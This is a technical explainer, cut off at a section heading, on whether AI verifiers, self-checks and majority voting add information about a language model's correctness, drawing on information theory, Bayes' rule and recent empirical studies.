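# Can a Separate Verifier Add Information Beyond a Language Model's Own Outputs?

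## Sampled answers and the ways of checking them

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The same model may answer a question correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, and the wording may not show which answer is right. Users therefore add a check, which may be a second look by the same model, a different model, a classifier trained on labelled mistakes, or a program that runs the code the model wrote. How much users can learn from a check depends on what it shares with the model it checks.

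Checking AI output with AI is now common practice. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Industry analyst Paul Nashawaty told Kerner that AI can help with review but that he would not make the agent that wrote the code its final validator. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes UK leaders in other kinds of business who fact-check one AI with another. In the research behind that article, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that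 later proved wrong or misleading.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that among people who build AI agents (systems in which a model takes actions as well as writing text), 74% use human checks, 52% use a language model as judge, and 42% use rule-based checks. Developers also use language models' judgments in training, as reward signals for reinforcement learning and to select synthetic data (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026), so a checker's mistakes can pass into later models.

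### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token the network computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then makes what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls a weighted random choice: it draws one token, with the probabilities as weights, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading token. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

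p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises the leading token's probability to 87%, and doubling it to 2 lowers that probability to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, and at zero the software picks that token every time. At any higher temperature, two runs can choose different tokens at the same point. Since every later probability depends on the text so far, sampling one bad token near the start can lead to a wrong solution.

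Answers often vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that should make them identical. Servers group the requests of many users into batches and split the arithmetic across many processors, and the grouping changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, this changes the last digits of the scores, which can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on the same tasks moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero, though it also describes specialised software that gives identical outputs. Some products do not let users set the temperature, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes of OpenAI's GPT-5.

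The same hardware effects also alter token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Token probabilities used as a measure of confidence therefore vary most in the middle of their range, where the answer is most in doubt.

### Errors that come and go, and errors that stay

A random error appears in only some of a model's samples for a question, while a systematic error appears in most or all of them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes much the same distinction for researchers who label texts with a model, and includes sampling among the sources of random error.

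Suppose a user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put this question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times with no other instructions. The model made a systematic error, failing all twenty times.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured the preference behind such answers in seven open models, five from the Qwen series and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It scored each model in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive", averaged over six phrasings of the question. Six models favoured walking, with scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, at −2.4. If answers were sampled directly from these odds at a temperature of 1, GPT-OSS-120B would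 still produce "walk" in about 8% of samples, which is a random error. With the same sampling, the model at +13.8 would produce "drive" about once in a million samples, so no practical amount of repetition would reveal its mistake.

Many errors fall between those extremes. In a follow-up to Jo's experiment, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same question right in only 6 of 20 runs under one fixed set of instructions, so repeated sampling could find the right answer. A model can also give a different wrong answer each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The disagreement is at least a warning, even though no answer was right. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered "2" or "3" in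 all ten trials; the correct answer is 1.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tried to measure how often a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Members of a graduate course drew 50 samples per question, at a temperature of 1, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the full GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions it was given, meaning that for everyone who ran the question, at least 80% of the samples agreed and no more than 30% were correct. On two questions whose listed answer was B, every participant who ran them got C in every sample. Each question went to only two or three people on average, and Ding warns that a minority of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. Shuffling the answer options also changed many majority answers, so part of the repeated error comes from the order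 of the options. Even so, errors that persist across 50 draws and a change of prompt are hard to attribute to sampling.

The pattern also appears outside multiple choice. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied models that read text and other elements from images. When its smaller Qwen model misread the same piece of text twice, the two misreadings were identical in 98.9% of cases, compared with 45.6% in a control with independent errors. Misreadings by InternVL3, a model from another family, also recurred more often than expected by chance, but by a much smaller margin.

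Comparing a model's samples with one another can expose mistakes on which they differ, but a mistake they all share looks the same as a well-established fact. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same problem in measurements that software extracts from scientific articles. A random error lies away from the cluster of correct values, and the values from other sources outnumber it. Once a systematic error has become the majority, no purely statistical method can tell it from the truth; that takes physics or a record of where the number came from.

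### Generator, verifier and verdict

The generator is the language model that produces the answer, and the verifier is whatever judges it. The verifier either accepts or rejects the answer directly, or gives it a score that the user converts into accept or reject by choosing a cut-off. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used this setup with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, wrote some reasoning, and finished with "correct" or "incorrect".

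Take an invented case of 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct.

| Verdict | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Reject | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 540 of 600, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 120 of 400, or 30%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 540 of 660, or about 82%. A user who accepted every answer would be right 60% of the time, so the verifier adds about 22 percentage points. Lu and colleagues call that difference verifier gain.

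These quantities are easy to confuse, and a verifier can score well on one that doesn't measure its benefit. If a generator is right 90% of the time and its verifier accepts every answer, the verdicts are 90% accurate but the gain is zero. The gain is also zero when a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at equal rates. Accepting half of each group from the 1,000 answers above would leave 300 correct and 200 wrong, which is still 60% correct. All the benefit comes from the gap between TPR and FPR. Working out how much that gap helps with repeated sampling and voting takes further calculation.

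### What a check shares with the generator

A verifier that would make the same mistakes as the generator tends to accept them, which raises its false positive rate (FPR) on the generator's systematic errors. It therefore matters whether the two share weights (the learned numbers that define a network), context (the text given to the network when it runs), training data, or evidence about the case at hand.

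| Check | Weights | Context | Training data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from the same pass | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| New pass with the same weights, in the same conversation | Same | Same, plus the finished answer | Same | Same |
| Same weights in a fresh context | Same | Question and answer only | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuned copy | Same starting point, then altered | Usually fresh | Same, plus labelled examples | Same for the case at hand |
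| Model of another family | Different | Usually fresh | Overlapping | Same, unless it has tools |
| Program or outside source | None | Only the input it needs | None | New |

The probability that the network gave to its own answer tokens comes from the same pass as the answer, so it needs no extra computation but is in no way independent of the answer. Other self-assessment signals, meaning signs of correctness that come from the generator itself, take more computation. Ding compared three of them on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The first, agreement, is the share of samples that give the majority answer. It needs many passes, but each is another attempt at the question and none of them examines an answer. The second, stated confidence, is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes on request. For the third, Ding showed the model its own most common answer and measured the probability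 it gave to the word "True", which already amounts to a new pass with the same weights. The rank correlations with correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering, were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the "True" probability. All three correlations are weak, and with so few questions the differences between them mean little.

A new pass has the advantage of reading the whole answer from the start, which the pass that wrote it could not do. But if it runs in the same conversation, it also reads the reasoning that led to the mistake. A fresh context removes that reasoning, and a change of context can matter a good deal even when the weights stay fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question every time on the bare prompt, but Jo got 85% correct by instructing it to set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding. In the follow-up,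 Sonnet 4.6 scored 100 out of 100 with that framework alone, but between 0 and 6 out of 20 when the framework was placed inside longer instructions. These experiments tested answering rather than checking, and the framework steers the model towards the goal it had overlooked. They still show that a systematic error can depend on the prompt as well as the model, so the same weights may avoid it under another prompt.

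Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A fine-tuned copy of the generator keeps most of what it learned, including any errors, but the labels marking which past answers were correct can come from outside the generator.

Models from different families, meaning different developers or separately trained lines, have different weights, but their training text still overlaps, and their errors can too. Jo reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking to the car wash, and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek giving the same advice for a distance of 50 metres. Using either to check the other would probably not have helped on that question. Studies also define families differently. Lu and colleagues count a base model and its post-trained version (which has had further training to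 follow instructions and reason) as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs share nearly all of their early training.

The evidence available to a model can change while its weights stay the same, which is one reason the table's order is not a ranking of accuracy. *Agent-as-a-Judge* contrasts a passive judge, which scores a fixed packet of material, with one that can run its own checks before reaching a verdict. A model that runs its own code and reads the error message gains a fact it lacked when it wrote the code, though its weights have not changed. A program used as a checker may share nothing with the generator and still test only a narrow property. A compiler, for example, can confirm that code is well formed, but not that it does what the user wanted.

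Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a model's confidence in an answer, say 90%, comes from a further computation in the network that evaluates the answer, or is the strength of the same signal that produced it. The second is how many more of the accepted answers are correct because of the check, and how much of that improvement the user could have had from the generator's own signals. Answering the first question does not settle the second, because a network might contain a distinct evaluating mechanism that learned from the same faulty text as the rest of it and would therefore approve the same false answers.

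## What counts as extra information

A short argument correctly applies a theorem to show that a model's check on its own answer adds nothing for a reader who already knows everything in the model's weights. It doesn't show that the check can never tell a user anything, because no user knows everything in the weights.

### The argument that a self-check adds nothing

Suppose a model with weights θ gives answer A to question Q, then accepts or rejects A in a second pass with the same weights. W is the verdict, and C is the answer's correctness, which is 1 if A is right and 0 if it is wrong.

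1. The second pass works only from the question, the answer, the weights and some random numbers for sampling, so W is a function of those four things.
2. The random numbers have no connection with whether the answer is right.
3. Processing data cannot create information about anything outside the data.
4. Therefore W carries no information about C beyond what Q, A and θ already carried.

Step 3 is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If X is connected with Z only through Y, then

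I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A photocopy of a smudged letter cannot show more of the original wording than the smudged letter does, no matter how good the copier is. Similarly, for a self-check, I(C;W | Q,A,θ) = 0, which means that C gives no information about W once Q, A and θ are known.

Aksu (2026) uses the inequality in *Odds Law* to limit how reliable verification can be. Let Z be all the evidence a system can observe. A series of verifiers that all work from Z can never support a more reliable decision than the best decision made directly from Z (Theorem 7.1). Together, their verdicts carry at most I(C;Z) of information about correctness. Aksu concludes that verifiers that re-read the same signal are redundant.

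That last remark does not follow from the theorem. The ceiling applies to the total information from all the verdicts, and the first verdict may provide far less. A second verifier with the same evidence is redundant if the first already extracted everything relevant, or if the two always agree. A single accept or reject is unlikely to capture everything relevant when Z includes the weights of a large model.

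Step 4 of the argument has a similar weakness. It treats the weights as known, whereas the user has only a question and an answer on a screen. For that user the inequality gives a different bound:

I(C;W | Q,A) ≤ I(C;θ | Q,A)

The right-hand side is the information about the answer's correctness that is in the weights but not in the text. It can be well above zero. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 70% probability as the capital of Australia and "Sydney" 30%, and it happens to sample "Sydney". The text doesn't show that the model gave "Canberra" 70%. A second pass that judges the answer "Sydney" uses the same weights and may well reject it. If it does, the user learns something that was in the model but not in its answer. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

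In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a paper about agents that keep beliefs they judge unjustified, Agolli (2026) distinguishes three things that the argument conflates. A system may contain information, meaning that someone who examined its internal states could recover it. The system may use that information to decide which conclusions to keep. It may also have access to the information when it assesses its own conclusions.

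Agolli cites measurements by Orgad and colleagues (2025) in which a model's internal activations contained more information about its errors than its own verdicts did. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, to detect wrong answers. For one model on one set of questions, the probe scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The probes transferred poorly to other sets of questions, so the size of the gap may not generalise.

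### When the question already fixes the answer

A person who is unsure whether 83 × 97 equals 8051 learns something from a calculator, but the argument implies that the calculator adds no information. The number 8051 has exactly one pair of prime factors, so a question asking for them already determines whether "83 × 97" is right. An ideal reasoner who knew the question and the answer would have no uncertainty left for a verdict to reduce, whether the verdict came from a calculator or a language model.

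In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to whole tasks. The paper defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where X is the prompt, Y is the target output and H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the prompt. No model can exceed this ceiling, whatever its size. For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, the prompt determines the answer, so the ceiling is 1 and the inequality doesn't limit what a model could achieve. A model that gets a sum wrong needs more computation rather than more evidence.

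Finding an answer can take much more computation than checking it. Dividing 8051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on doesn't find a factor until the 23rd prime, 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. The gap also depends on the person, since someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² can immediately write down the factors as 90 − 7 and 90 + 7.

Some answers have no shortcut for checking them. If a model correctly states that 8053 is prime, a checker who knows only trial division has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work as answering the question from scratch.

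Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, put numbers on the effect of computation with a search problem. The thing to find is in one of n positions, each equally likely, and a searcher has inspected b of them. The searcher has then gained, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits

With 1,024 positions, that comes to 2.8 bits after 256 inspections, 5.5 after 512 and the full 10 after all 1,024. The data and the 10-bit ceiling stay the same throughout, and more inspections bring the searcher closer to that ceiling.

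An older paper supplies a measure of information that takes the observer's limits into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of prediction methods that an observer can actually carry out. For each method they take the average surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gave to what really happened. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. Usable information is the difference:

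I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a realistic V, the two can differ, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a message encrypted using RSA with a known public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so the encrypted text and the plain text carry the same mutual information about whatever the message concerns. A reader with ordinary computing power can get almost no information from the encrypted text, so decrypting it creates usable information.

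Processing can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better: processing makes existing information easier to use but creates none, so the inequality still holds. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information. The argument against self-checking works only if the theorem covers both. For example, a worked multiplication can give a person more usable information about the factors of 8051 without changing the mutual information.

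*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength using only the rules of the game and its own play. By classical measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because a short program can specify the rules and the training method.

More computation does not always produce something a learner can use, though. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They used three equally short rules and ran each for the same number of steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training continued. Similarly, a long second pass may produce a sound derivation or only more text.

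### Facts that the question does not settle

The question "When was Adam Kalai born?" does not contain enough information to work out the date. Majumdar puts factual questions in a middle category of tasks, where the prompt does not determine the answer but more context could. For other tasks, such as creative writing, Majumdar holds that no amount of context would determine the output, because part of what makes it good has no fixed value.

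For a factual question, a model's evidence is what its weights retain from training and what the prompt contains. The Canberra example worked because the training text had covered the fact and sampling had obscured it. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different wrong birthdays, its weights may not have contained the correct date. In that case, a second pass might still usefully reveal that the model lacks the date, but it could not supply it.

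The self-checking argument holds without qualification when the weights cannot contain the fact. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) gives an example from mathematics teaching. A pupil's wrong answer in algebra may fit more than one misconception, and a tutoring model has to work out which one the pupil has. If the model sees only the problem and the answer, then by the paper's Corollary 4, reasoning of any length adds zero bits of information about which misconception it is. Training could teach the model which misconceptions are common, but reasoning does not add to that knowledge. Another answer from the pupil could distinguish between the possible misconceptions. The corollary does not establish whether longer reasoning makes the model overconfident, which the paper leaves as an empirical question.

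Zenil and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. In their account, computation improves access to what the evidence already implies, and only observation changes the evidence. A verifier of factual answers can get new evidence from different training data or by looking up information when it checks an answer.

Misleading evidence is harder to deal with than missing evidence, because a second pass tends to accept a false belief the model learned in training. Zenil and colleagues warn that when one family of models both makes the proposals and judges them, a rising score may reflect growing agreement within the family rather than growing competence.

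### Information beyond the signals already in hand

For someone deciding whether to pay for a check, the useful comparison is with what the generator's own signals already show. Let S stand for those self-assessment signals. The incremental information of a verdict is

I(C;W | S) = H(C | S) − H(C | S,W)

where H(C | S) is the uncertainty about correctness that remains once S is known, and H(C | S,W) is what remains once the verdict is known as well.

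In the Canberra example, a user who sees only the text learns a lot when the second pass rejects "Sydney". The same verdict adds much less information for a user who also saw that the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 30%, because that probability had already provided most of the warning.

The invented verifier from the previous section, with a generator accuracy of 60%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, shows the calculation. Suppose first that the user has no other signals. Before the verdict, the uncertainty about correctness is

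−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits

The verifier accepts 66% of answers. Of those, 81.8% are correct, which leaves 0.684 bits of uncertainty. It rejects the other 34%, of which 17.6% are correct, and that leaves 0.672 bits. The average after the verdict is

0.66 × 0.684 + 0.34 × 0.672 = 0.680 bits

so the verdict is worth 0.971 − 0.680, or about 0.29 bit. It removes roughly 30% of the uncertainty.

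A second verdict tells the user nothing new if it is an exact copy of the first, because anyone who knows the first can predict the second with certainty. It adds about 0.19 bit if it comes from a verifier with the same error rates whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A fresh sample from the first verifier will usually add an amount between these two, since part of that verifier's error is random and part will recur.

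Agolli gives a hypothetical example in which two sources of information overlap. An AI agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable outside evaluator has warned that each is probably defective. In fact, 100 are well-founded, and Agolli supposes that these are true and the other 900 are false. An internal signal determines whether the agent keeps a conclusion after a warning. The agent cannot use that signal when it assesses itself, and relies instead on a separate cue, such as the result of a fallible check.

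| Internal signal | Self-assessment cue | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The cues alone carry about 0.09 bit of information about whether a conclusion is well-founded. They add only 0.03 bit once the internal signal is known, because the two sources largely overlap. Agolli uses "screening" for the limiting case in which one source adds nothing once the other is known.

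Overall accuracy can hide this. The self-assessment approves a conclusion when its cue is favourable and rejects it otherwise, and it is right 920 times out of 1,000. But it rejects 101 conclusions that the agent would keep, and it is wrong about 57 of them. Always letting it overrule the agent would throw away more good conclusions than bad ones.

The remaining 0.03 bit is still useful because it divides the conclusions that the agent keeps into a group that is 97% well-founded and a group that is 56% well-founded. Suppose that reporting a good conclusion adds one unit, reporting a bad one subtracts one, and properly verifying one subtracts a fifth of a unit. Verification is then worthwhile only in the second group, and nobody could tell the groups apart without the cue. Bits measure the reduction in uncertainty, whose practical value depends on the decisions that the user has to make.

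### What nobody can measure without labels

Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the gap at that level is 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps over all the model's answers. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that nobody can determine this average without labels, meaning a record of which answers were right.

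Wang's Theorem 7 gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method that uses no labels. The bound is min(L,1)/2, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap can change as confidence changes. When L is 1 or more, the bound is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method may do no better than always guessing the middle value. Using more queries or more signals from inside the model does not lower this bound. Corollary 8 extends the result to a separate judge of any ability that sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

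The proof uses two hypothetical worlds in which the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but that confidence is accurate in only one of them. A method without labels gets identical data in both and so returns the same number, which must be wrong in at least one world by at least half the difference between the two true values.

Wang's second world is impossible. It puts accuracy 1.0 above confidence when confidence is already high, so a model that was 90% confident would have to be right 190% of the time. Making the model overconfident in the second world avoids the problem. For example, a model could report 90% confidence on every answer and be right 90% of the time in one world and never in the other. The true calibration errors would be 0 and 0.9, so any single estimate would miss one of them by at least 0.45. This minimum error approaches Wang's 0.5 as confidence approaches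 100%. If the model is instead right 60% of the time in the second world, the minimum error is 0.15.

Wang's own data show that a model's average confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Of three models tested on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, Llama-4-Maverick had the highest average confidence (0.99) but the lowest accuracy (73%). Llama-3.1-405B had an average confidence of 0.96 and answered 84% of the questions correctly.

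Even so, within each model, higher confidence went with higher accuracy. The rank correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, all statistically significant. Wang claims in the abstract that self-evaluation without labels gives "exactly zero information about calibration", which is a fair summary of the worst-case theorem. The heading of the relevant section, "Self-Evaluation Provides Zero Information", leaves out calibration, and the paper's own correlations show that this broader claim is false.

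A model's confidence can rank its answers well without matching their accuracy. Suppose that answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time and answers at 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. In a second case, the same confidence levels correspond to accuracies of 60% and 30%. A user without labels cannot tell which case applies, but keeping only the more confident answers raises accuracy in both. Theory alone cannot rule out a third case, in which the less confident answers are right more often, so Wang needed labels to rule it out for these models.

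Wang also tested whether confidence predicts the size of the calibration gap and reports mostly non-significant correlations, but this supporting claim is weaker than it looks because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the non-significant share as 80% and mentions 27 pairs of benchmark and model, but no whole number out of 27 rounds to 80%. The body gives the share as 89% of 14 pairs, which is also impossible, since 12 of 14 is 86% and 13 of 14 is 93%. The 80% may come from the results table, where eight of ten correlations are non-significant.

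The tests had so little statistical power that they would usually miss a real relationship. They compared groups of answers at different confidence levels, and most answers had such high confidence that few groups remained. The table gives a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67 three times, which is what three groups would produce.

Corollary 8 also assumes that nobody has ever tested the judge. Suppose a user has measured a judge on labelled answers and found that it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the generator's accuracy on a new, unlabelled batch is p, the judge will accept a share a = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p), so

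p = (a − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3)

An acceptance rate of 66% then implies an accuracy of 60%, and the generator is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than that. The estimate depends on the judge's error rates carrying over to the new batch. Wang notes that a monitor trained on one set of data cannot detect miscalibration on another without some labels from the second, so a user whose questions have changed has to label a sample of the new ones.

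## How accepting and rejecting changes the reliability of sampled answers

How far a user can trust an accepted answer depends on the verifier's TPR and FPR, and on how often the generator is right to begin with. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the three. With p for the generator's accuracy, T for the TPR and F for the FPR,

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

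The numerator is the share of all answers that are correct and that the verifier accepts, and the denominator is the share of all answers that it accepts.

In the invented case of 1,000 answers, p was 0.6, T was 0.9 and F was 0.3, so precision is 0.54/0.66, or 81.8%. If F rises to 0.7, as it might when the verifier and the generator tend to make the same mistakes, precision falls to 0.54/0.82, or 65.9%. The verifier still accepts 90% of correct answers, but its improvement over the generator's 60% accuracy shrinks from 21.8 percentage points to 5.9.

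The same rule is simpler in odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

odds after acceptance = odds before × T/F

The generator's odds are 3 to 2. Multiplying them by 0.9/0.3 gives 9 to 2, which is again a precision of 81.8%. Since only the ratio T/F matters, lowering a small F increases precision more than raising a large T by the same amount. Raising T from 0.9 to 1 would bring precision to 83.3%, while lowering F from 0.3 to 0.2 would bring it to 87.1%.

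### What verifier gain predicts

In the same symbols, verifier gain (precision minus the generator's accuracy) is

gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The gain is small when the generator is almost always right or almost always wrong, because one kind of answer is then too rare for filtering to change much. The table shows one verifier, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, checking four generators.

| Generator's accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain (percentage points) |
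|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 |
| 30% | 56.3% | 26.3 |
| 60% | 81.8% | 21.8 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |

Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict the results of rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested the prediction on all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing ten attempts per question and keeping the last attempt if the verifier accepted none. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. A user can therefore compare verifiers from a single round of labelled verdicts, without running the resampling, although the size of the improvement is harder to predict.

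### Resampling a mixed set of questions

According to Lu and colleagues, accuracy under unlimited resampling converges to the verifier's precision. This is true for a single question, or for many questions that are equally hard for the generator. If the questions vary in difficulty, the verifier's precision can overestimate that accuracy.

Suppose the generator has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, and the same verifier has the same precision of 81.8% when it judges one answer to each question. But it accepts 84% of the answers to the easier questions and only 48% of the answers to the harder ones, so the easier questions supply 64% of the accepted answers. Resampling until the verifier accepts gives every question one accepted answer. The accepted answers are then 96.4% correct on the easier questions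 and 56.3% correct on the harder ones, for an average of 76.3%. Accuracy therefore improves by 16.3 percentage points, less than the verifier gain of 21.8.

The discrepancy is largest when all errors are systematic. Suppose the generator is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest. One round of filtering again gives a precision of 81.8%. With resampling, the generator tries again whenever the verifier rejects an answer, and the verifier has a 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer. After ten attempts, it has accepted a wrong answer to 97% of the questions the generator can't answer. Accuracy ends up at 60%, the same as without a verifier. If the verifier instead rejects a given mistake every time, the question ends with no answer, which is better than a wrong answer but still leaves the question unsolved.

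In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) measured this effect on 128 competition maths problems. The generator was Pythia-1.4B, a small, weak model. A large store of its samples contained no correct answer to 64% of the problems. Bae simulated verifiers with chosen error rates and gave the model a budget averaging 16 attempts per problem, shared across the pool of problems. A problem left the pool once the verifier accepted an answer to it. With a perfect verifier, the model solved 14.6% of the problems. With a verifier that accepted 5% of wrong answers, it solved 12.7%, and 79.4% left the pool with a wrong answer, so only about one in seven accepted answers was right.

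This model was right in only 1.3% of its samples, so even with an FPR of 5%, wrong answers had far more chances to pass than right ones. Cutting the FPR to 1% reduced the share of falsely accepted problems to 15.4%, but more than half of the accepted answers were still wrong. Current models would solve most of these problems, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of questions that a model mostly fails.

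### Voting without a verifier

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. The generator answers the same question several times, and the user takes the most common answer. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

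If each question has only one possible wrong answer, a majority of three votes is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table applies this formula to the mix of easier and harder questions.

| Method | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no check | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority of 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% |
| Majority of 25 | over 99.9% | 1.7% | 51% |
| Resampling until the verifier accepts | 96.4% | 56.3% | 76.3% |

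Voting removes random errors but entrenches systematic ones. On the easier questions, it does slightly better than the verifier. On the harder questions, the generator's samples tend to agree on a wrong answer, and more votes only make that answer more certain to win. The verifier can turn odds of 3 to 7 into odds of 9 to 7 because the example assumes that its verdicts separate right from wrong answers even where the generator usually fails. If F were above 0.39 on the harder questions, most of the accepted answers to them would also be wrong.

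Voting does not always improve with more samples, although the textbook lists steady improvement as one of its properties. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if any wrong answer to a question is more probable than the right one, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches zero as the number of votes increases. In the paper's tests on Mathematical Olympiad problems, accuracy fell once the number of votes passed 15, and on one problem the wrong answer "2" came to dominate. A right answer with a probability of only 30% can still win if no single wrong answer reaches 30%.

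Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger. Bahuguna also used agreement among the first few samples to decide which questions needed the full vote, which saved samples but added almost nothing to accuracy.

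Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which affects voting in two opposing ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on the MATH-500 problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. But the models were also right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled. In a wider comparison on MATH-500, eight votes closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, both for models that reasoned and for models that did not.

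Althoubi also weighted the votes by signals of the generator's own confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, none beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple testing. These signals added little information beyond the agreement among the sampled answers.

### Picking the best of several answers

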